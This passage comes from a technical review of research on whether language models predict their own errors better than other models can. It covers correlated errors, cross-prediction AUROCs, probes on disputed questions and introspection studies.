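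*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 67 models all missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That is 5.2%, about twice the share predicted by a statistical model fitted to how often pairs of models fail together. With only 17 such problems, the estimate is uncertain, and a few of them may have wrong answer keys. There were only two *FinGREAT* passages that all 44 models tested got wrong. Thus, on most questions that models commonly find hard, many models fail but some succeed.

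Models that fail on the same question also tend to give the same wrong answer, so agreement between them can make a shared error look reliable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard (33% expected by chance) and 42% of the time on the second (13% expected by chance). *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a rate of 87% for legal questions. A majority vote of its 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

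But random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for this in a study of 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question would match anyway. Pairs still shared wrong answers more often than expected. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the excess averaged 0.17 for the pairs whose writing was most similar in structure and 0.09 for the least similar pairs. The correction doesn't account for some questions being harder than others, so part of the excess may come from questions that both models found hard.

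None of these studies establishes why models make the same errors. Kim and colleagues found more agreement on errors between models from the same company or with the same base architecture, but even after controlling for these factors, they found that accurate models agreed more. Zotos and colleagues suggest that the training text matters. Specialised knowledge appears in it rarely compared with basic knowledge, so models trained on similar text will tend to lack the same facts, which would fit the earlier results on obscure subjects. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among models trained to follow instructions, perhaps because developers use similar examples for that training. Ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys would add to the overlap in errors.

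## Does a model predict its own errors better than another model does?

Models tend to fail on the same questions, so researchers can test whether a score contains anything specific to the target model by using another model to predict the target's errors. The target's self-prediction advantage is how much better it predicts its own errors than the other model does. This advantage may come from privileged information. If the other model does just as well, the target's own states gave it no visible benefit.

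### Two predictors and two targets

A comparison on a single target can mislead. Suppose model A predicts its own errors with an AUROC of 0.80, and model B predicts A's errors with an AUROC of 0.75. A may have privileged information, or it may just be better at this kind of prediction, for example because it recognises obscure subjects more reliably. To tell these explanations apart, both models have to predict both models' errors. The results, invented here, might look like this:

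| Predictor | AUROC on A's errors | AUROC on B's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Model B | 0.75 | 0.73 |

Model A predicts both its own errors and model B's errors better than B does, by 0.05 AUROC in each case. A is therefore the better predictor overall, and its AUROC of 0.80 on its own errors is not evidence that it has privileged information about itself.

Comparing values along a row can also mislead. A predicts its own errors better than B's, but B also predicts A's errors better than its own. A's errors are easier for both models to predict, perhaps because the questions vary more in difficulty for A.

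The solution is to average the self-prediction advantage over the two targets. If AB stands for the AUROC of predictor A on target B, and so on, the average is

self-prediction advantage = ½ × [(AA − BA) + (BB − AB)] = (AA + BB − AB − BA) / 2

In the example this is (0.80 + 0.73 − 0.78 − 0.75) / 2 = 0.

The formula works if each AUROC is the sum of the predictor's general skill, the predictability of the target's errors, and a bonus s when the predictor and the target are the same model. AA + BB and AB + BA then both include the two models' skill and the predictability of both targets' errors, but AA + BB also includes two bonuses. The difference between them is therefore 2s, and half of that is s. AUROCs don't follow this sum exactly in practice, so the result is only a rough measure.

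With more than two models, we can make the same comparison by subtracting the models' average AUROC on each other from their average AUROC on themselves. Xiao and colleagues had five models of 4 to 8 billion parameters predict their own and one another's errors without training for the task. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for all five models, with AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.84, so it predicted the other four models' errors better than they did themselves. The average AUROC was 0.685 for models predicting their own errors and 0.694 for models predicting each other's.

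### The first test

Kadavath and colleagues used this design to check whether P(IK) was only measuring question difficulty. They took two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different training text. One was trained on a high-quality collection repeated four times, and the other on a single copy of that collection mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text.

The researchers recorded which trivia questions each of the two models could answer. They then trained a separate copy of each model on each record, which gave four versions of P(IK).

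| Starting model | AUROC on A's errors | AUROC on B's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.8633 | 0.8460 |
| Model B | 0.8631 | 0.8717 |

The self-prediction advantage is (0.8633 + 0.8717 − 0.8460 − 0.8631) / 2, or about 0.013. Out of every hundred pairs of one right and one wrong answer, predictors that started from the target model put about one more pair in the correct order than predictors that started from the other model.

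Kadavath and colleagues called the results mixed but encouraging, because the advantage appears for only one target. B predicted its own errors better than A did by 0.026, but the two models predicted A's errors equally well. A may still have had information about itself. If B was generally better at predicting errors by about 0.013, and each model gained about 0.013 when predicting its own, the two effects would cancel out for A's errors and add up for B's, which would match the table.

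The result could also be due to chance, since it comes from one pair of models and the researchers gave no margin of error. But the two models were unusually alike, with the same architecture and some of the same training text. A less similar second model might have done worse, which would have made the advantage larger.

### Checking answers and recognising hard questions

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, found that Mistral 7B predicted LLaMA-2 7B's errors better than LLaMA-2 did. They trained the predictors on about 20,000 graded answers and showed them both the question and the answer of the model being assessed.

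They also trained classifiers on sentence embeddings from sBERT and an OpenAI model. These classifiers did about as well as probes on the hidden states of LLaMA-2 and Mistral. Fine-tuning the language model itself, which means continuing its training on the new task, worked much better than either. The researchers concluded that what the predictors learn is probably not specific to the target model.

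However, the comparison between Mistral and LLaMA-2 tests predictions of only one model's errors, LLaMA-2's. Mistral predicted them better than LLaMA-2 did, but a good enough predictor would do so even if LLaMA-2 had some information about itself that Mistral lacked.

Kapoor and colleagues then asked how the fine-tuned predictors worked. They suggested that a predictor might either recognise the kinds of questions that the target often gets wrong or check the answer. They compared this to noticing a friend's mistakes in foreign languages. A listener with a record of how often the friend goes wrong in each language needs only to recognise the language, while a listener who speaks the language can hear the mistakes directly.

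To separate recognising questions from checking answers, the researchers replaced the target's answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original labels. For example, if the target had answered a question correctly, the predictor saw a wrong answer labelled "correct". The predictor could still learn from this data which questions the target tended to miss, but not how to check answers. It did about as well as a probe, but clearly worse than the predictor trained on the real answers. Recognising questions therefore explains part of the original predictor's success, and checking answers explains much of the rest.

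Neither ability requires privileged information, so the experiment helps explain how outsiders can predict errors this well. It does not test whether the target model has additional information about itself.

### Two large models predicting each other

Xiao and colleagues compared how well a model predicts its own errors with how well another model predicts them, both with and without the answer. Their main pair, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, have the same number of layers and the same hidden state size, so fine-tuning should affect them similarly.

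Both models answered questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and an LLM judge with the answer key marked the responses. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on about 10,000 graded examples to predict its own results and the other model's. They asked the fine-tuned model whether a named model would answer, or had answered, correctly, and used the probability of "yes" as the score. They tested the predictions on about 3,500 other questions.

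| Predictor | Qwen's errors, question only | Llama's errors, question only | Qwen's errors, with answer | Llama's errors, with answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.753 | 0.838 | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.784 | 0.788 |

When the models could see the answer they were judging, Qwen predicted both models' errors much better than Llama did. The researchers attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it answered 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama answered 78.3%. When Llama gave a wrong answer, Qwen often knew the right one and could spot the mistake. Without the answer, the models had nothing to check, and the gap between their predictive accuracy was much smaller.

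The self-prediction advantage is 0.013 when models see only the question and −0.017 when they also see the answer. A general difference in knowledge can't explain the negative value, because the formula cancels out such differences. More likely, a model that has learned something false tends to give the wrong answer and then accept it when checking, while another model may not have learned the same falsehood. Kadavath and colleagues also noted that models tend to find their own answers more plausible. This bias toward their own answers could hide privileged information, which is a second reason to remove the answer.

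Xiao and colleagues emphasize accuracy more than AUROC. From the question alone, Llama was 77.6% accurate at predicting whether it would be right, and Qwen was 78.2% accurate at predicting whether Llama would be right. But Llama was right on about 78% of the questions, so always predicting "right" would have been about as accurate, which makes accuracy a poor way to compare these predictors. The AUROCs of about 0.75 show that both could distinguish right answers from wrong ones to some extent.

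The researchers also published AUROCs for pairs of smaller models. The table below gives the self-prediction advantage for each pair, calculated with the formula above.

| Models | Question only | With answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | 0.013 | −0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | 0.009 | −0.014 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | 0.005 | not reported |
| Models A and B of Kadavath and colleagues | 0.013 | not reported |

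All four values are positive when the prediction uses only the question, and both are negative when it includes the answer. We would expect this pattern if models were slightly better than other models at predicting their own errors but worse at checking their own answers.

But the positive values are no larger than the variation between experiments. Xiao and colleagues report two AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B predicting its own errors from the question alone, 0.719 in one set of comparisons and 0.730 in another. The difference of 0.011 is about the size of the supposed advantage, so the evidence is compatible with an advantage of about 0.01 or with none.

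Xiao and colleagues concluded that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness, but in a summary for general readers they limit the claim to several settings they tested. The limit matters because MMLU is not ideal for detecting such information. Each question has four options, so a model that doesn't know the answer will still be right about a quarter of the time. Its hidden states might correctly indicate that it lacks the fact, but a prediction of error based on them would count as a mistake when the model guesses right. Ashuach and colleagues also argue that a real advantage can be invisible on a full test set when the models agree on most questions.

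### Learning from eight models' results

If most of what predicts a model's errors is common to many models, other models' results should help predict that model's errors. Xiao and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the results of eight models, with each result labeled by model name. They compared this predictor with versions of Qwen3-8B that were each fine-tuned on the results of a single target model. All the predictors saw the target's full response.

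For Llama3.1-8B, the eight-model predictor had an AUROC of 0.890, against 0.857 for the one trained only on Llama's own results. The eight-model predictor was better than the single-model predictors for all eight targets, with an average AUROC of 0.866 against 0.825.

Part of this gain came from more training, because the eight-model predictor had eight times as many examples. When the researchers let both kinds of predictor train until they stopped improving, the AUROC gap for Llama3.1-8B narrowed from 0.033 to 0.018, with 0.912 for the eight-model predictor and 0.894 for the other.

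Other models' results could help the predictor by giving it more practice at checking answers and by providing information about which questions are hard for models. When the researchers removed the response, leaving only the question, the eight-model predictor had an AUROC of 0.781 and the single-model predictor had 0.735. There were no answers to check, so the gain probably came from learning which kinds of questions are hard for models in general.

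The predictor also made little use of the target's identity. In a version given only the question and the letter of the chosen option, removing the models' names during training lowered the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847. A predictor trained on the single target reached 0.810 with the same information. Most of what the eight-model predictor had learned therefore applied to all the models rather than to their individual performance profiles.

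The predictor reached 0.876 even on Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model that was not among the eight. A predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own results reached 0.853.

With Qwen3-8B as the target, the eight-model predictor had an AUROC of 0.867, and Qwen3-8B trained on its own results had 0.835. Both predictors started as copies of Qwen3-8B, so both had access to whatever its hidden states contain about its own knowledge. The comparison therefore shows the value of the additional results, but it doesn't show that a different model can predict Qwen3-8B's errors better than Qwen3-8B can.

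Llama3-70B offers a better comparison. After training on its own results, it predicted its own errors with an AUROC of 0.788. The eight-model predictor, built on a model with about a ninth as many parameters, reached 0.849. Since both saw the responses, Llama may again have been at a disadvantage in checking its own answers. Even so, the eight-model predictor is the better choice for someone who wants to know which of Llama's answers to trust.

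### Probes on unfamiliar kinds of questions

The strongest evidence against this sceptical view comes from tests on new kinds of questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on trivia, and the probes transferred better to geography and arithmetic than question-only predictors did.

The results were similar on two other sets of questions. On questions about the birth years of notable people, the probe's AUROC was higher than the question-only predictor's for all six models, by 0.06 to 0.13. On questions about which country had won a particular Olympic event, the probe did better for five of the six, by 0.01 to 0.20, with the largest gain for Llama 3.3 70B. The exception was Qwen 2.5 7B, for which the question-only predictor reached 0.62 and the probe 0.59.

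Making the question-only predictor more powerful did not help it transfer. The researchers replaced its simple classifier with a more flexible one based on decision trees. On trivia, this version beat the probe for all six models, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.90. On questions about people, cities and medals, it did worse than the simple version for every model, apparently because it had learned patterns in the trivia questions that did not apply elsewhere.

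The probe had less opportunity to learn which trivia topics are hard. It uses a single direction in the hidden states, and as few as 160 trivia questions were enough to find a useful one.

A model's ability to predict its own correctness could be a sign of self-knowledge if it transfers to new questions. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) argue in *Looking Inward* that a link between features of a question and the chance of a right answer is unlikely to hold when the type of question changes greatly. If a model can still predict its own correctness then, they count that as evidence of introspection, meaning knowledge that comes from the model's internal states and not from its training data.

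But successful transfer doesn't have to come from self-knowledge, because a predictor outside the model can transfer too. Xiao and colleagues applied their eight-model predictor, trained on exam questions, to trivia. Its AUROC was 0.896, compared with 0.895 for a predictor trained on trivia. Their predictor's input included the answers, so the result does not apply directly to probes that use only the question.

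The experiment by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also lacked a comparison with another language model's hidden states, which might have transferred just as well.

Ashuach and colleagues compared probes on several language models, but they trained and tested on the same kinds of questions. They used three target models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and an encoder of similar size. On factual questions, probes on the target's own states did slightly better than probes on the encoder, but for two of the three targets they did no better than probes on another language model. On mathematics, probes on the encoder and on another language model did as well as probes on the target.

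Where one model seemed to have an advantage in predicting its own errors, its states were also the best for predicting the other models' errors. General skill is enough to explain this pattern, which also appears in the invented table at the start of this section. The results suggest that an encoder is too weak a comparison, at least on factual questions. They don't show whether another language model's states would also transfer to unfamiliar questions.

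### Predicting behaviour instead of correctness

A model can have a much larger advantage over other models when it predicts what it will say rather than whether it will be right. Binder and colleagues asked models to predict details of their response to a given prompt, such as its second character, without first writing the response. The researchers then ran the prompt separately to check the prediction.

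They fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and trained another model on the same number of examples of that behaviour. The test used six sets of prompts that were not in the training data.

| Predictor | Correct about Llama 3.1 70B | Correct about GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did. The formula gives a self-prediction advantage of 14.8 percentage points. More training did not enable GPT-4o to predict Llama as well as Llama predicted itself, since GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

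Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour after it had learned to predict itself. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about its own behaviour. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it was not just repeating what it had learned about itself before the change.

A possible mechanism is self-simulation. Given the words "Near the summits of Mount", a model might internally compute that it would continue with "Fuji" and then work out that the second character is "u". Another model would have to guess which mountain the first would name. Self-simulation would also explain why the models fail to predict properties of their long responses, such as the name of the main character in a story, because a model can't compute a whole story internally before it replies.

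#### Why correctness is different

Binder and colleagues describe predicting one's own correctness as a variant of their task, but they note that the second character of a response depends only on the response, whereas correctness also depends on a fact about the world. Even a perfect simulation of its own response would therefore not be enough for a model to predict whether that response was true.

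Self-simulation could still help if the model also computed the probability of its response, which Binder and colleagues suggest it could turn into a statement of confidence. An outsider with only the question would have to estimate that probability. Since token probability is often a good predictor of errors, one might expect a model that used it this way to have a clear advantage over outsiders. The advantage was about 0.01 in the question-only experiments, which suggests that models make little use of this information or that outsiders can estimate most of it from the question.

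The choice of task also affects which model has the advantage. Binder and colleagues chose prompts to which different models respond differently, so another model's own response was a poor guide to the target's. When the task is to predict correctness, models are right or wrong together on most questions, so another model can do well by predicting whether it would answer correctly itself.

A model does not always have an advantage in predicting even its own behaviour. Binder and colleagues trained Llama and GPT-4o to predict whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Llama's access to its own states was not enough to put it ahead, though with only one target model, GPT-4o may simply have been the better predictor.

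#### Similar models as outsiders

Another objection is that a model may predict itself better only because it is more similar to itself than to any other model. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) controls for how similar two models' internal predictions are, since models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones. With this control, it finds no additional benefit from being the same model. The paper also points out that the models in Binder's study needed fine-tuning before they showed strong signs of introspection.

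*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) offers an explanation that fits both sets of results. Models predict themselves better than they predict others because each has access to the concepts it learned in training, which doesn't require a separate ability to observe its own processing. A very similar model would have learned many of the same concepts, so it could make many of the same predictions.

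Whether the target's information counts as privileged thus depends on which outside models it is compared with. A near copy of the target may have information that an unrelated model lacks. The target's advantage is useful to someone choosing a model to predict its errors, whatever the source of that advantage. But to support a claim about introspection, the outside model should be as similar to the target as possible, as in the experiment by Kadavath and colleagues.

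More recent work also finds that better self-prediction need not involve privileged information. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested 18 models on nine kinds of questions about their own behaviour, including how likely they were to answer a question correctly. It measured improvement over a simple rule that uses only the model's overall results, such as always giving its average accuracy. A model therefore gets no credit for predicting its average accuracy, but it can still get credit for predicting lower accuracy on hard questions.

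Strong models still made simple mistakes. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to a math word problem. When the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini in all ten. Both had predicted that the statement would not change their answer.

Zeng and colleagues then trained models from three open families to make such predictions, and the models' overall scores improved. From tests of how well the training transferred between models, they concluded that the models had become better at predicting behaviour, but that the improvement was not direct evidence of privileged access to the causes of their answers.

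## What do tests on questions where models disagree show?

Xiao and colleagues found that, on ordinary test sets, other models predict a target model's errors about as well as the target does. Ashuach and colleagues argue that the target may still have privileged information about its own errors, because two models succeed or fail together on most questions. On those questions, a correct prediction for one model is also correct for the other. They therefore test predictors on the disagreement subset, the questions that one model answers correctly and the other wrongly.

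### How agreement hides an advantage

Suppose that models A and B each answer half of 1,000 questions correctly. Both are right on 400, both are wrong on 400, only A is right on 100, and only B is right on the other 100. Suppose also that each model's hidden states contain a yes-or-no signal of whether that model will answer correctly. The signal is correct 70% of the time and nobody could work it out from the question, so each model has privileged information by construction.

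A researcher trains one probe on model A's states and another on model B's, both to predict A's errors. Because A answers half the questions correctly, the AUROC of a yes-or-no signal equals the share of questions on which it correctly predicts whether A is right.

| Questions | Number | Probe on A's states | Probe on B's states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right or both wrong | 800 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
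| Only one right | 200 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

On the 800 questions where the models agree, B's signal about itself works just as well for A. On the 200 where they disagree, B's signal is wrong about A whenever it is right about B. A's advantage is 0.40 on these 200 questions but only 0.08 over the whole test, because they make up a fifth of it.

B's probe could make up the 0.08 difference in AUROC if, for example, B's states also encoded question difficulty slightly better than A's. The two probes would then have the same AUROC, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that A has no privileged information. Averaging over both targets, as the formula for the self-prediction advantage does, would cancel out B's greater skill but not the dilution.

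Ashuach and colleagues found that hidden states from Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, gave the best predictions in seven of nine comparisons on the full factual test sets, including most of the comparisons about other models. This could reflect either general skill or information about Gemma's own success, which would also predict the other models' success on most questions.

Disputed questions help because generic difficulty is of little use on them. In a simple model from educational testing, the odds that a test-taker answers correctly are e^(a − d), where a is the test-taker's ability and d is the question's difficulty. If model A has ability a and model B has ability b, then

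P(only A is right) / P(only B is right) = e^(a − d) / e^(b − d) = e^(a − b)

Difficulty cancels out of the formula, so knowing that a disputed question is hard doesn't help predict which model got it right. A score that measured only difficulty would therefore have an AUROC of 0.5. Real models won't follow the formula exactly. For example, one model's accuracy may fall faster than another's as questions get harder, and difficulty would then help predict which model is right.

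### The first test on disputed questions

Kadavath and colleagues had already studied disputed questions in 2022, using the same two 12-billion-parameter models as in their crossed training. They compared the models' average P(IK) on trivia questions that only one model answered correctly.

| Disputed questions | Number | Mean P(IK), model A | Mean P(IK), model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right, B wrong | 650 | 0.463 | 0.409 |
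| B right, A wrong | 826 | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model's P(IK) was about 0.06 higher on the questions that only it got right than on the questions that only the other model got right. Generic difficulty can't explain this, because if one group of questions were easier, both models should have had a higher P(IK) on that group.

The difference is small. Each model's average P(IK) was below one half even on the questions that it answered correctly and the other model missed. Kadavath and colleagues report averages but not an AUROC for these questions, so it is hard to say how often P(IK) would identify the right answers.

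The performance profile could also explain the result of this comparison. The researchers trained A's P(IK) on A's results and B's on B's results. If A was better at history and B at sport, each P(IK) could have learned this from its training labels, and so could an outsider with the same labels. The crossed training avoids this problem because both starting models learn from the same record. Kadavath and colleagues repeated that experiment on the disputed questions alone and report, without giving figures, that the results were similar to those on the full test. There, only one of the two targets had an advantage.

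### Probes trained on all questions and tested on disputed ones

Ashuach and colleagues trained every probe on the target model's results, whether the probe used hidden states from the target or from another model. Both probes could therefore learn which kinds of questions the target tends to get right.

The three main target models were Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each also served as an outsider for the other two, as did an encoder of similar size. The factual questions came from Mintaka (about 4,000), TriviaQA and HotpotQA (about 10,000 each). The models saw the HotpotQA questions without the documents that normally accompany them, so they had to answer from memory. The math problems came from MATH (10,000) and GSM1K (1,000 grade-school word problems). Every model always chose the most probable next token, so no disagreement was due to random sampling.

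Pairs of models disagreed on 16% to 24% of the factual questions, 25% to 30% of MATH and 14% to 22% of GSM1K. The researchers trained the probes on all questions and tested them on the ones where the models disagreed. On those questions exactly one model in the pair is right, so an outside probe trained only on them could have learned to detect whether its own model succeeded and predict the opposite for the target.

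On the disputed factual questions, the probe on the target's own states beat the best outside probe in all nine combinations of target and question set. The differences were all statistically significant, and remained so when a small neural network replaced the logistic regression. In mathematics, the target's own probe had no such advantage.

The researchers then added a larger model, Qwen3-32B, both as a fourth target and as an outsider for the other three. The table shows how far the AUROC of the target's own probe exceeded that of the best outside probe on disputed questions. The first number in each cell is an average over the layers, which are the successive stages of a model's processing, and the second is for the best layer. (The paper's caption describes both sets of numbers as layer averages, but its text makes clear that the second set is for the best layer.)

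| Target | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.023 / 0.056 | 0.034 / 0.081 | 0.025 / 0.035 | −0.010 / 0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.032 / 0.065 | 0.018 / 0.030 | 0.020 / 0.042 | −0.011 / −0.007 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.016 / 0.033 | 0.015 / 0.039 | 0.015 / 0.031 | −0.004 / 0.011 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.000 / 0.005 | 0.022 / 0.012 | 0.015 / 0.045 | −0.009 / 0.001 |

The factual advantage for the three smaller models averaged 0.022 over all layers and 0.046 at the best layer. When Qwen3-32B was added to the outsiders, two of the smaller models' nine layer-averaged differences, both on Mintaka, were no longer significant. Qwen3-32B as a target had a significant layer-averaged advantage on TriviaQA and HotpotQA but not on Mintaka.

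In their summary, Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual advantage as about 5%. This is not 0.05 of AUROC. It is the share of the outsider's shortfall from a perfect AUROC that the target's own probe makes up:

share = (AUROC of own probe − AUROC of best outside probe) / (1 − AUROC of best outside probe)

For Gemma on TriviaQA, the layer-averaged difference of 0.034 corresponds to a share of 6.8%. The same difference would correspond to 34% if the outsider's AUROC were 0.90, so the percentage is hard to interpret without the AUROCs.

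We can also use the formula to estimate those AUROCs. If 0.034 is 6.8% of the best outside probe's shortfall, the shortfall is 0.50, so that probe had an AUROC of about 0.50 on the disputed questions and Gemma's own probe had about 0.53. On the full TriviaQA test, the same calculation gives about 0.73 for the outside probe and 0.75 for Gemma's own.

On disputed questions, the target's own probe had an AUROC of about 0.54, averaged over layers and the nine factual combinations for the smaller models, compared with 0.52 for the best outsider. At the best layer, the averages were 0.56 and 0.51. So a probe that looks useful on an ordinary test can be little better than chance at predicting which of two models will be right when they disagree.

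Ashuach and colleagues expected low values on disputed questions, because these tend to be questions a model could easily have answered either correctly or incorrectly. A probe trained on the full test will also have learned a lot about difficulty, which is less informative on these questions. Both reasons probably contribute to the low values.

If the advantage of 0.022 is real, an ordinary test would be unlikely to show it. Models disagree on about a fifth of the questions, so by the arithmetic of the invented example, the advantage would shrink to roughly 0.004 over the whole test. That is smaller than the difference of 0.011 between two measurements of the same quantity by Xiao and colleagues. Because of this masking, question-only comparisons on full test sets could miss privileged information, but that information would also add very little to predictions on those sets.

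### Is the comparison fair to the outsider?

On disputed questions the two models' labels are opposite, so any information that an outside probe has about its own model's success lowers its score. In the invented example, the probe on B's states fell to 0.30, while an outside probe with no information would have scored 0.50. The probe on A's states scored 0.20 above chance, but its measured advantage was 0.40 because the probe on B's states scored 0.20 below chance.

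Training on the full test set makes this penalty likely. B's success predicts A's success on most of the training questions, so the probe learns to rely on it. The researchers then test the probe only on questions where the two models disagree, and there that prediction is wrong.

The penalty can even make a model appear to have an advantage when its states contain no information about its own success. Suppose that only B's states contain a signal. A probe on A's states would have an AUROC of 0.50 everywhere. The probe on B's states would have an AUROC of 0.62 on the whole test but 0.30 on the disputed questions, so A would appear to have a self-prediction advantage of 0.20 on those questions.

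The penalty does not make the factual result an artefact, because it arises only if B has information about its own success that A's states lack. If both models' states contained the same information in an equally usable form, the two probes would make the same predictions on any selection of questions. A consistent difference therefore shows that some model's states contain information that another's lack. However, the penalty makes the size of the difference unreliable, and it prevents a comparison of a single pair from showing which model has the information.

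For Gemma on HotpotQA and Llama on TriviaQA, the target's own probe had a layer-averaged AUROC of about 0.50, which is chance level, and the outsider's was slightly lower. In these two cases, the target's significant advantage could come entirely from the penalty. At the best layer, the target's own probe was above chance in all nine combinations, at about 0.53 to 0.59, while the best outsider ranged from 0.48 to 0.55. Choosing the best of several layers can inflate an AUROC somewhat, but the pattern suggests that the target's states contain some information about which disputed questions it will get right.

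It is less certain whether that information is privileged. A model with extensive knowledge of French cinema may represent questions about French films in more detail than another model does, which would make it easier for a probe to learn the model's strengths and weaknesses within that subject. But a stronger outside model might represent the same questions in as much detail. The result on Mintaka lost significance after the researchers added Qwen3-32B, which is a small sign that the choice of outside model matters.

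#### A test that uses the penalty on purpose

Cases where two labels disagree can also help identify what a probe detects. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) applies the same idea to a different pair of variables: whether an answer is correct and whether the model judges it correct. These usually agree, so a probe trained to detect correct answers might instead be detecting the model's own judgement.

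Lu tested four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems and questions about film actors. Lu kept questions for which a model had given at least one right and one wrong answer, selected one of each, and asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct. The right and wrong answers being compared therefore came from equally difficult questions. Lu also dropped pairs in which the model's judgement of either answer was not confident.

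Lu then computed the average difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers on one kind of question, and used it as a probe to score answers to the other kind. The probe was tested on right answers that the model had rejected and wrong answers that it had endorsed. In all eight comparisons, the endorsed wrong answers tended to score higher. Although the probe was built using only correctness labels, its scores tended to match the model's judgement when that judgement was wrong.

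These cases were selected for conflict, so they do not show how often such a probe would fail in ordinary use. Lu shows that an AUROC below 0.5 on conflicting cases can reveal which of two correlated variables a probe relies on. An outside probe that mainly followed its own model's success should therefore score well below 0.5 on questions where the models disagree. The best outside probes in the factual experiments scored close to 0.5, so either they relied little on their own model's success or other information, such as the target's performance profile, offset its effect.

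#### The distribution-shift reply

Ashuach and colleagues also consider the objection that questions on which models disagree are unusual and might favour a model's own probe for reasons unrelated to privileged information. They reply that such a general shift should harm both probes equally, but the outside probes declined more.

The recovered AUROCs suggest that most of the decline was common to both probes. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the target's own probe fell from about 0.75 to 0.53 and the best outside probe from about 0.73 to 0.50, a loss only about 0.016 larger. The penalty would also produce an unequal decline, because the researchers chose questions on which the outsider's label was the opposite of the target's. The reply therefore answers the objection that a shift affects both probes alike, but not the objection that the test treats them differently.

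The significance tests can also make small differences look more certain than they are. Ashuach and colleagues divided each data set into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, repeated this for each part, and ran a paired t-test across the ten results. These results are not fully independent, because any two of the training sets share most of their questions. The advantage has the same sign across three models, three question sets and two kinds of probe, which is stronger evidence than any single significance test.

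### Facts, mathematics and depth in the network

The factual advantage is near zero or slightly negative in the early layers. It becomes reliably positive from about layer 10 to 15, 25% to 40% of the way through the layers tested, and grows towards the end. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the signal reflects whether the model is retrieving the fact from memory, a process that develops over the middle and later layers.

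The early layers mostly represent wording and grammar, so if the advantage came from reading the question's surface better, it should have appeared there. The layer results therefore favor the retrieval explanation. But they don't solve the problem of the penalty, which would also grow with depth if the outsider's later layers contain more information about its own success.

The probes appear to get much of their signal from the people and things that a question mentions. In another experiment, the researchers reduced each question to its names and nouns, put them into a sentence of the form "This text discusses…", and trained probes on the target's hidden states for that sentence. These probes kept about three quarters of the original probes' AUROC advantage over chance on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and MATH, just over half on Mintaka, and none on GSM1K. In MATH, words such as "eigenvalue" indicate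 the topic, whereas the nouns in GSM1K give little indication of the calculation.

This experiment used the full test sets, so it mainly explains the ordinary AUROCs and not the advantage on disputed questions. A model's response to a name could include both public information, such as how famous the person is, and private information, such as whether the model has learned the relevant fact.

The evidence that a model's own probe has no advantage in mathematics is stronger for MATH than for GSM1K. Each pair of models disagreed on at least 2,500 MATH problems, more than on any of the factual sets, and the difference between the two probes stayed near zero at every depth. For Gemma, the recovered AUROCs on disputed problems were about 0.66 for its own probe and 0.67 for the best probe using another model's states. Gemma's success on these problems was therefore partly predictable, but its own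 states were no more useful for predicting it than another model's.

For Llama, both probes had an AUROC of about 0.4, well below chance. They tended to rate the disputed problems that Llama solved as riskier than the ones it missed. This could happen if the probes had learned to detect difficulty and Llama's accuracy depended less on difficulty than the other model's did. The result also shows that a low AUROC on disputed questions doesn't necessarily mean the hidden states contain no useful information, since a rule that works on the full test can rank the questions in this subset in the wrong order.

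On GSM1K, the pairs of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 problems. With so few, the AUROC of a random score would have a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05, even if right and wrong answers were equally common. At the best layer, the outside probe's AUROC was higher by 0.145 for Gemma, 0.090 for Llama and 0.096 for Qwen2.5-7B, and lower by 0.015 for Qwen3-32B. These results give no sign of a self-prediction advantage, but they are too noisy to show how large the outside probe's lead is or to rule out a self-prediction advantage as small as the one found on factual questions.

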